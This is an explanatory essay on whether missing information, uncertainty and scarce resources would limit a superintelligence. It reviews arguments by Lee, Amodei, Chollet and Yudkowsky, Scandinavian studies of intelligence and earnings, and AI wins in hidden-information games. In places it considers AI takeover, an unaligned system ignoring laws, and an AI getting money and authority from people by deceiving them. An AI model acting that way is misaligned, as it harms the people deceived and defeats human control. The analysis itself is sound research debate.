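# Would imperfect information, uncertainty and scarce resources limit a superintelligence as they limit human geniuses?

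## What is the argument that the real world would limit a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but still has to obey physical law. Nobody has built one, and philosophers, computer scientists, economists and the heads of AI companies disagree about what one could do. Some expect it to outwit humanity in war, business and science about as easily as a chess program beats a grandmaster. Others think chess is a poor comparison because, in the real world, facts are missing, the future is uncertain and resources are scarce. They think these limits would hold back a vastly more intelligent agent much as they hold back brilliant people.

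Chess has had this place in the debate since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the game prominently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that machines might far surpass people at almost every cognitive task and then take over the world. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, responded in his newsletter, Understanding AI, with the essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (November 2023). Lee argues that Bostrom and his followers generalised from an unusually convenient game.

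### What makes chess convenient

Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole position, whereas poker is a game of imperfect information because players cannot see one another's cards. Chess is also deterministic, meaning that the rules fix exactly what each move does. A program can therefore work out where a move leads without any information from outside the computer.

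Lee illustrates this with a chess program that he and two fellow students wrote in 2001. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored each final position by adding up the value of the pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook), and then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. An average position has about 35 possible moves, so there are roughly 1.5 million four-move sequences, and each extra move multiplies the work by 35. Faster computers can search deeper, as can better algorithms that concentrate on the likely lines of play. Today's engines look dozens of moves ahead.

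Players measure the result on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. A win counts 1 and a draw ½, and for a player rated *d* points above the opponent

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 200-point lead raises it to 0.76, and a 400-point lead to 0.91. Lee gives Stockfish, the strongest engine of 2023, a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human, 2839. The 706-point difference gives Stockfish an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−706/400)), or about 0.98. Over a hundred games, that could mean 96 wins and four draws. This estimate is rough because Elo ratings are properly comparable only within one pool of players, and engines mostly play other engines.

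### Lee's argument in steps

Lee does not number his steps, but the essay's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. In chess both players see everything, and simple fixed rules settle what each move does.
2. A program can therefore improve at chess by calculation, so better algorithms and more computing power keep making it stronger.
3. Most tasks that matter, such as inventing a technology, fighting a war or running an organisation, are not like this. They take knowledge of the world at least as much as they take computing power.
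4. Knowledge does not carry over from one task to another as computing power does. Much of it sits with particular people and firms, and new knowledge often comes only from slow trial and error.
5. So computing power will not take machines as far beyond people in these tasks as it has in chess.
6. So no single system will become better than people at everything and take over the world.

Premise 2 is less clear-cut than it looks, because chess takes knowledge too. In a comment under the essay, a reader pointed out that chess is far too large for exhaustive search, so programs rely on rules of thumb. For example, the rules of chess don't assign a rook five points; people learned that value over thousands of games and then typed it in. DeepMind's program AlphaZero later acquired such knowledge without human games. It played against itself for nine hours, then played a hundred games against Stockfish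 8, an earlier version of the engine, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Computing power can therefore produce knowledge if the machine has a perfect simulator to practise in. The rules of chess provide one, but nobody has a perfect simulator of a war or a company. I think most readers would agree that Lee's contrast survives, but it is now between tasks where a machine can generate its own experience and tasks where it has to get experience from the world.

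To support premise 3, Lee gives the example of a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after twenty textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they mostly repeat what she knows. From this he suspected, in 2023, that AI systems would start to level off around human performance on many tasks, having reached the edge of what humans know. But the example shows only that reading repeated material adds little. It leaves open what somebody could do who had reached the frontier in every field at once, which no human has time for (a second commenter estimated ten years for a single specialism). Combining existing knowledge might or might not produce many advances before new observations became necessary.

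In support of premise 4, Lee also argues that knowing French literature thoroughly does not make an AI system better at designing rockets, and that rocket companies know things about rockets that they have not published. Lee draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about dispersed knowledge. This is local, private or unspoken knowledge that is spread over many people and never collected in one place. Lee also draws on Thomas Edison's remarks about how much of invention is perspiration.

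### Three limits

"The real world is messy" covers at least three separate obstacles, and an agent overcomes each in a different way. One example is a general planning to attack a town.

The general lacks information about where the defenders keep their reserves. The uncertainty this causes is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge or better reasoning could remove it. A scout might find the reserves. Sometimes reasoning alone is enough. For example, someone unsure whether 7,387 is prime can work out that it equals 83 × 89.

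This kind of information is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. Asking whether it is in the first four halves the possibilities, a second question halves them again, and a third leaves one box, so finding the prize takes three bits. In general, *n* equally likely possibilities take log₂ *n* bits. A searcher who asks about the boxes one at a time needs about 4.4 questions on average. A clever searcher needs three, and so does a superintelligence, because no ordering of yes-or-no questions does better on average. Without any questions, a superintelligence has the same one-in-eight chance of picking the right box as anyone else.

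Even after locating the reserves, the general faces an uncertain future and cannot be sure whether fog will roll in at dawn or which company will break first. Part of this uncertainty is epistemic, and a better weather model would reduce it. Part may be aleatoric, meaning that it remains for a given observer however well that observer reasons, as with a fair coin's next toss. Another observer who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might predict the toss correctly more than half the time, so an agent that builds better instruments can turn some aleatoric uncertainty into the epistemic kind. In a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, better instruments soon bring little further benefit, because forecasts beyond a certain prediction horizon are no better than a simple baseline. An agent may still cope by feedback control,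 which means observing repeatedly and correcting as it goes, as a helmsman does who cannot foresee the gusts.

Finally, the general may know all this and still lack shells. Scarce resources include materials, money, energy, time and other people's cooperation. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a later piece in Understanding AI, gives this limit more weight than the 2023 essay did. It reviews a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. It objects that chess players start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. Chess can also be played from unequal positions, at material odds, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

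### Three conclusions of different strength

Step 5 of Lee's argument says that machines will not get "as far" beyond people. That could mean any of these:

- There is an absolute ceiling, a best possible performance that no agent can exceed.
- There are diminishing returns, so that each further unit of intelligence or computing power adds less than the one before.
- There is no decisive advantage, so that even a much more intelligent system could not reliably get its way against people.

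Writers on both sides slide from one to the next, and the evidence for one often does nothing for its neighbour.

How much a ceiling matters depends on how far human performance is below it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, call this distance "headroom" and give two reasons why it can be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They assume a stronger superintelligence than the one defined above, with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and memory, so any ceiling they find also applies to weaker systems. But they say that many tasks leave ample headroom. The hard part of the argument is showing that a ceiling is low, since it is easy to prove that one exists somewhere.

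Even when outcomes are barely predictable, a slightly better predictor can gain a decisive advantage over many repeated decisions. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and a gambler who knows this bets on heads at even money against someone who thinks the coin is fair. No amount of reasoning about past tosses will let the gambler call more than 51% of tosses correctly, which is one percentage point better than guessing. But after 10,000 equal bets, the gambler has about a 98% chance of being ahead. The same knowledge gives hardly any advantage to an agent that gets only one bet, as in a war where defeat would be final.

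Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. If output grows with the square root of intelligence, doubling output takes four times the intelligence, but output never stops growing. Whether returns diminish at all can depend on how you measure them. Carlsen was rated 2840 in March 2026, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), a Chess.com news report. Stockfish's estimated rating has risen by a little over 100 points since 2023, to about 3650. That gain raises its expected score against Carlsen only from 0.98 to 0.99, but raises its expected score against an opponent at its own 2023 rating from 0.5 to about 0.65.

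The inference also fails in the other direction. A system could prove theorems far beyond any mathematician, with no apparent limit to its ability, and still be unable to seize a power station guarded by people. So someone can doubt that AI could take over the world without believing that its intelligence will level off.

Lee ends up close to this position. He distinguishes a weak superintelligence thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that steady growth in computing power will eventually give AI systems superhuman performance on most or all cognitive tasks. The strong thesis is that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. Lee rejects the strong thesis but, when questioned by his friend Sam Hammond, concedes that the weak one is entirely possible, since he sees no "special sauce" in humans that a machine must lack. This is hard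 to reconcile with his earlier suspicion that performance would level off near the human level, although the qualifiers "many tasks" and "eventually" allow him to hold both views.

The concession does little to weaken his argument, because the strong thesis requires one system, broad mastery, great speed and a resulting takeover, and is false if any of these is missing. Lee himself forecasts many competing systems with different strengths. But refuting the strong thesis gives little assurance of safety, since people could still lose control to several systems acting together, or to one that took decades.

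### The reply that intelligence finds ways round

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts most of Lee's obstacles but draws a different conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can direct laboratories and people through a computer. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or society limits the pace of progress.

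In between he proposes to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force with no planes left gains little from another pilot. Amodei's guess at what plays the part of the planes has five items:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
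- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could see only marginally further ahead in a chaotic system than people and computers can today.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits, clinical-trial rules and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy.

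Of Amodei's five factors, data corresponds to Lee's missing information, complexity to the uncertain future, and the other three mostly to scarcity, especially of time. Amodei also distinguishes the short run from the long run. At first, these factors greatly limit what intelligence can achieve. Later, he expects, intelligence increasingly "routes around" them, although they never disappear completely and physical laws stay fixed. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, physicists might build a bigger accelerator, and reformers might improve the system of clinical trials.

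A small economic model shows why that distinction matters. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split the economy into a physical sector with output *P* and an intelligence sector with output *I*, and combine the two with a standard formula whose main parameter sets how easily one can substitute for the other. In a simple case where the two are complements, total output is 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*). If, for illustration, *P* stays at 1, total output is 1 when *I* is 1, 1.8 when *I* is 9 and 1.98 when *I* is 99, and it never reaches 2. If the two are perfect substitutes, total output is (*P* + *I*)/2, which grows without limit as *I* grows. Kording and Marinescu treat the sectors as complements in their baseline, which makes returns to intelligence saturate, but they take the parameter's value from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing,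 and nobody has measured it for superhuman intelligence.

The saturation also depends on *P* staying fixed. If *P* rises to 2, the limit rises to 4. Amodei's view of the long run is in effect that intelligence will raise *P* by designing better tools, robots and experiments. That seems right, but his examples also show that raising *P* can require a large physical project, such as building a bigger accelerator.

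Amodei's evidence that the gains would be large comes mainly from biology. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He infers that people who are better at making connections could make hundreds of comparable discoveries, and that more talent could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. CRISPR shows that a known fact can go unused for decades. But Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, chose the example after it had succeeded, and we can't learn from it how many promising connections failed when tried.

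Bostrom described another way around missing information when Lee interviewed him in October 2023. If a molecular design depends on quantities that nobody has measured, a smarter designer can search the huge space of alternatives for one that works whatever those quantities are. How often such designs exist is an empirical question, and Lee was not persuaded that they would spare an inventor much of the trial and error.

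Human constraints, one of Amodei's five factors, need separate treatment if the worry is takeover. They limit his imagined system partly because it is aligned, meaning it shares human aims well enough not to want to break laws or hurt people. He says that an unaligned system brings back the subject of risk, which his essay sets aside. Such a system could ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow, and it would need people to run the laboratory until it had machines of its own.

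## What do the careers of very intelligent people show?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, but researchers can study how the lives of people with different levels of intelligence turn out. If very intelligent people mostly lead ordinary lives, something other than intelligence must be holding them back, and it might hold back a superintelligence too.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

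François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this case in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He was arguing against the idea that an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI would repeatedly improve itself and soon far surpass them.

Chollet argues that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Our surroundings are richer today, but Chollet thinks they still determine how much a good brain can do. "The bottleneck is our circumstances," he writes, in a passage Crivello quotes at length in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. If so, improving the brain alone would achieve as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

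His evidence is the careers of exceptional people. If the brain mattered most, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, pointed to William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs. But Barak thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough.

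In December 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky doubts Chollet's description of the careers of geniuses, and borrows a retort from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had simply named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. But Yudkowsky's main objection is that these careers would tell us little about machines even if Chollet had described them correctly, because all human brains are nearly alike.

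Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. He concludes that complex brain machinery must be close to universal, and that a genius has a slightly better version of what everyone has. Einstein's brain was neither 100 times larger nor 10,000 times faster than other people's.

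He then argues that, by Chollet's reasoning, someone who noticed that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets should have concluded that no human could walk on the Moon.

That comparison is weaker if culture sets humans apart more than individual brainpower does, as Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They write that Newton was not smarter than Archimedes but lived later and had more to build on, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors had much the same brains as we do. On this view, the step from chimpanzee to human happened once, when a species became able to accumulate knowledge across generations. An AI system would join in that accumulation and wouldn't necessarily make another such step. Yudkowsky could answer that chimpanzees lack such a culture because of their brains, and that machines may be able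 to share knowledge in ways people can't. The comparison therefore shows that a difference between brains can matter enormously, but it doesn't establish that the difference between humans and a more intelligent AI will matter as much.

Yudkowsky's other counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and became far better than any person. No human, however gifted, could have reinvented the game alone and then beaten its masters, so the best human performance is not in general a limit on what a mind can do. He challenges Chollet to say what makes other problems different from Go. One fair answer is that a machine can practise Go, like chess, in a perfect simulator. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds for problems such as mathematical proof, where a computer can check its own work, but the question remains open for most others.

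### Who becomes a chief executive?

Examples of individual geniuses can support either side. Crivello notes that Einstein worked out special relativity as a patent clerk while many professors had more time, more colleagues and better libraries, which suggests that circumstances were not the limiting factor. But we know about Einstein because he succeeded, and we have no record of equally clever clerks who didn't. Statistics on whole populations avoid this problem. Sweden has some of the best, because its army tested nearly every man at about 18 for decades.

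*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the test scores to study whether a democracy can attract competent leaders. Barak and Edelman used the averages below, which come from that paper, in an argument about AI. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about 0.1% score more than three above it.

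| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
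| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score about a third of a standard deviation lower in intelligence. Barak and Edelman infer that skill at processing information helps less in jobs that involve planning over many years and among many people, because the results of such plans are hard to predict. If that skill were the key to leading a company or a country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, which would have little or no advantage over a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

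One pattern in the table fits this less well. Among chief executives, average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Larger firms have more people and usually longer plans, so if intelligence mattered less in such work, we might expect scores to fall, or at least stay level.

A rival explanation for why leaders score below doctors is that firms also choose them for other qualities. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the army's records on 1.3 million men with later data on who ran companies, and found 26,000 chief executives. Besides testing each man's cognitive ability, the army had psychologists interview him and grade him on traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. This non-cognitive grade predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive score did, though the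 cognitive score also helped, even in comparisons within the same family. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height.

If a board gives equal weight to four unrelated traits, one of them intelligence, and picks a candidate whose total is two standard deviations above average, that candidate will on average be only one standard deviation above the mean in each trait. The person chosen would score lower on intelligence than the average Swedish doctor, even though in this example each extra point of intelligence improves a chief executive's performance by as much as the last. Doctors have had to get into medical school, which selects heavily for academic ability whatever the job itself requires.

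Barak and Edelman accept that there is more to intelligence than IQ, but answer that the main advantage of AI systems will be processing large amounts of information quickly, which is roughly what IQ tests measure in people. They also doubt that firms paying such high salaries would keep hiring less clever chief executives if smarter ones did much better. Adams and colleagues lend this second answer some support. For every head of a large company, they found over a hundred men in other managerial jobs with a better combination of traits. So talent of this sort is not scarce, and firms could have hired more of it if they had wanted to.

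This does suggest that boards, choosing among the people available, wouldn't give up much experience or character for an extra standard deviation of intelligence. The same would apply to an AI system that was more intelligent than people and otherwise no better suited to leading them. But the Swedish records contain nobody comparable to a system that was also steadier, more persuasive and better informed.

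### Does ability level off among top earners?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the test scores and later earnings of 59,000 Swedish men across all occupations. Average ability rose with pay over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this, on the theory that family background and early advantages that build on themselves explain great success better than ability does. Fortune (2023) quoted their conclusion that people in jobs with extraordinary pay are no more deserving than people who earn half as much. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the research covered only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

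In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) repeated the exercise in neighbouring Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country, and found no plateau. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored on average a full standard deviation higher than men in the middle of the earnings distribution, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Average scores rose most steeply at the very top of the earnings distribution. In Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen took this as support for a claim in his book *Talent* that the best performers in almost any field are extremely smart.

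*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier and very preliminary note, compares the Finnish results with the Swedish ones. The two curves look very similar up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, after which the Swedish one flattens and the Finnish one climbs. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest possible test score, whereas in Sweden the share with that score falls steeply near the top of the earnings distribution.

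Terviö could not explain the difference. It may arise from how each country's records separate wages from capital income, since very successful people may take much of their reward as profits or shares. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) make this more plausible in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, which found that cognitive ability in Sweden predicts capital income much better than it predicts earnings from work. Total income could therefore keep rising with ability even where wages level off. But Terviö's Finnish results hardly changed when he left out income from running a business. The plateau appears in only one of the three countries, and the samples from the other two are much larger, so it would be unwise to treat it as a general fact about intelligence.

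Even if the plateau is real, extra ability might still help people earn more. Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by income and compared how clever the groups were. To learn how much intelligence helps, we need to group people by intelligence and compare their earnings. The results can differ because, if luck decides which of many able people become very rich, the very rich will be no cleverer than the merely well-off, even though cleverness improved everyone's chances. When Terviö grouped Finnish men by test score, average earnings rose with scores across the whole range, and slightly faster at the top.

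Chollet's claim that ability and success are only loosely connected has stronger support. Among Finnish men around the 10th percentile of earnings, the top quarter on the cognitive test scored better than the typical man at the 80th percentile. Many clever people earn little, and a test score is a poor predictor of any one person's career.

Pay is also a poor measure of the abilities that people worry about in a superintelligence, such as inventing weapons or making discoveries. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, comes closer to measuring these. It gave the SAT, a college entrance test, to children of about 12 or 13 and followed them for decades. Even among participants in the top 1% of ability, those who scored higher as children were more likely to earn doctorates and patents as adults. The top 1%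 covers a wide range of ability, starting about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and including the one person in 30,000 who is more than four above it.

Finnish patent data show a similar pattern. Terviö cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median. None of this proves that ability caused the achievements, since gifted children may also get better schooling and more encouragement. But it fits Barak and Edelman's view that intelligence helps an engineer more than a chief executive. It fits Chollet's view less well, because the cleverest people still seem to get further at the frontier of research, where one would most expect circumstances to hold everyone back equally.

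### From people to machines

All of these studies compare people with other people, so a flat curve within the human range doesn't show whether intelligence far above that range would help. If the lowest apples on a tree hang five metres up, tall people pick no more than short people, and a graph of apples picked against height is flat. A ladder would help there, but the graph would be just as flat for a tree with no apples, where a ladder would be useless.

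Likewise, the rising curve in the Finnish and American results doesn't show that a machine far beyond the human range would achieve proportionally more, because returns might flatten just outside the measured range. We also can't extend the curve by giving the machine an IQ. IQ scores reflect how a person ranks among other people, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

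Some differences between an AI system and a genius don't depend on IQ, however, and it is easier to say what they would change.

Speed is the simplest. Suppose waiting for the outside world takes up a share *w* of a project's time, and thinking takes up the rest. Thinking *s* times faster then makes the whole project

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. If a fifth of the time goes on waiting, thinking 100 times faster makes the project about 4.8 times faster, and no amount of speed can make it more than 5 times faster. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. According to the formula, this amounts to assuming that they would spend about 2% of a normal project waiting. That may be reasonable for some kinds of programming,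 but it is far too low for a biologist who has to wait weeks for cells to grow. Speed makes time less scarce and helps with any uncertainty that reasoning can remove. It doesn't supply a missing measurement, and it doesn't help anyone call a fair coin.

Copying AI systems would ease the shortage of talent. Every human expert has to spend decades learning from scratch, and nobody could make a second von Neumann. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as they have computers for. The copies could try many approaches at once. If the owners allowed it, they could also work in thousands of firms and laboratories and pick up some of the dispersed knowledge that no single person can collect.

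A million copies of an AI might not achieve a million times as much as one. People don't combine that well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech, and copies could exchange information much faster. But they would tend to have the same blind spots, so agreement among a thousand of them might be little better evidence than one copy's opinion. They also need chips and electricity. Crivello quotes an estimate that the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines used about a megawatt, as much as 50,000 human brains.

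An AI system can also absorb far more text than a person can. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. They expected future systems to train on a trillion tokens, which would take a person about half a million years at that rate (their essay says five million, but that seems to be a mistake). Chollet himself observes that as science grows, people have to study for longer and specialise more narrowly. A system with knowledge of every field would avoid that problem and might find connections that no specialist could see. It would still lack information that nobody has written down, that companies keep secret or that nobody has yet observed.

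Finally, machines don't get tired. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year is working less than a quarter of the time, and retires after about forty years. An AI system could work day and night on a problem that would take longer than a human career. But a system that doesn't tire can still make mistakes. If it had a 1% chance each hour of making one it couldn't recover from, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred hours of work. And some opportunities come only once, no matter how long a system can wait.

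A human genius has hands, legal rights and a place in society, and can sign a contract or rent a laboratory. An AI system would have to get money, equipment and authority from people, at least at first, either by being useful to them or by deceiving them. Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could explain.

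## Do hidden information and material handicaps protect weaker players in games?

Missing information, luck and scarce resources occur together in people's careers, so we can't tell from careers how much each one matters. Games let us test them separately, because a designer can hide the pieces without changing the rest of the game, remove one side's queen, or keep the rules secret, and then count each side's wins.

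### Why players bluff at random

In poker, unlike chess, the best move depends not only on the current position but also on what a player would have done with different cards. Suppose Anna and Ben are playing for a $100 pot, and Anna has one last chance to bet $100. Her hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and Ben's hand wins only if hers is worthless. If she bets, Ben can call, by putting in $100 to see her cards, or fold and give up the pot.

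If Anna bets only with her unbeatable hands, Ben will fold every time, so she wins $100 with each good hand and nothing with the worthless ones. If she always bets, Ben should always call. Her best plan is to bet with every good hand and half the worthless ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. When Ben calls, he then wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, so calling gains him nothing on average. His best plan is to call half the time, because if he called less often, Anna could profit by bluffing more.

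Anna's bluffs break even, since half win $100 and half lose $100. But they give Ben a reason to call some bets, so her unbeatable hands now win $150 on average. Across all her hands, she averages $75 instead of $50.

Both players have to randomise. If Anna bluffed with every second worthless hand, an observant opponent could spot the pattern. Each player also has to reason about what the other may hold, given their play so far.

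In a game this small, choosing at random can protect a weaker player completely. If Ben calls at random half the time, Anna can't make more than $75 a hand, however clever she is. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where the unexploitable strategy is to choose each option with equal probability. Someone who does that with a die will break even over time against a superintelligence. But this only works if the player knows the right probabilities, and in large games nobody knows them exactly.

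The amount of hidden information also varies between games. In Texas hold'em poker, each player has two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands, or about 10 bits. In the board wargame Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, or about 110 bits.

### From poker to Stratego

Among games with hidden information, programs beat the best professionals at poker first. In 2017, Libratus outplayed champions at two-player hold'em with aggressive "overbets" that top players did not then use, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions. In 2019, its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, tested a new program, Pluribus, at six-player hold'em. It played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind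 is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes).

Also in 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar surpassed 99.8% of ranked human players at StarCraft II, a computer wargame in which both sides move at once and see only the ground near their own units. An earlier version had won all ten of its games against two professionals, then lost a game to one of them after DeepMind made it view the map through a movable window, as people do. Some of its earlier advantage may therefore have come from seeing more at once, although a single game is weak evidence.

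Stratego was harder. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website in April 2022, but *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount that record. Most strong players had left the site by then. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

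Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, Ataraxos, which by the summer of 2025 was clearly better than any human. It learned by playing 163 million games against itself. They then trained a second network to predict an opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far, which was possible because the computer running the practice games tracked the identity of every piece.

Before each move in a match, Ataraxos uses this second network to sample plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It simulates its candidate moves under those arrangements, up to 40 turns ahead, and averages the results. Then it raises the probabilities of the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. When the developers replaced the network's guesses with much cruder ones, the program's strength fell by about 70 Elo points, though the error margins overlap slightly.

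The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the game calls the best Stratego player ever. The series lasted three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900.

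The table lists this result with others from 2025 and 2026. A draw counts as half a win. Barrage is a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces per side.

| Game | Program | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15–4–1 | 85% |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38–0–2 | 95% |
| Barrage | Ataraxos without look-ahead | Sébastien Crot, world no. 3 | 36–2–12 | 74% |
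| Barrage | Ataraxos without look-ahead | Axel Hangg, world no. 4 | 29–4–17 | 62% |
| Barrage | Ataraxos without look-ahead | Pim Niemeijer, world no. 1 | 26–3–21 | 55% |
| Barrage | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, world no. 1 | 31–5–14 | 67% |
| Fog of War chess | Obscuro | The previous best program | 834–33–133 | 85% |
| Generals.io | Unnamed agent | One of the two strongest humans | 189–0–67 | 74% |
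| Generals.io | Unnamed agent | The other | 32–0–18 | 64% |

Fog of War chess is an online variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player often can't tell which of a million positions is on the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, samples at most a few hundred of them, and works out a strategy for that sample. It also models what the opponent may believe, which allows it to bluff. Obscuro played about 120 games against people, including the top-ranked player, and Zhang and Sandholm conclude that it is stronger than any human.

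Generals.io is a real-time wargame with a partly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics chips. The agent then came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder.

So hidden information no longer keeps the best humans ahead in these games, even when there is a great deal of it, though it does seem to reduce the AI's margin. Ataraxos scored 85% against the best human, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is about 700 points, which gives it an expected score of 98%. Sokota and colleagues explain that strong Stratego players have to randomise a great deal, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess. They also warn that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly for this reason,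 so the comparison is rough.

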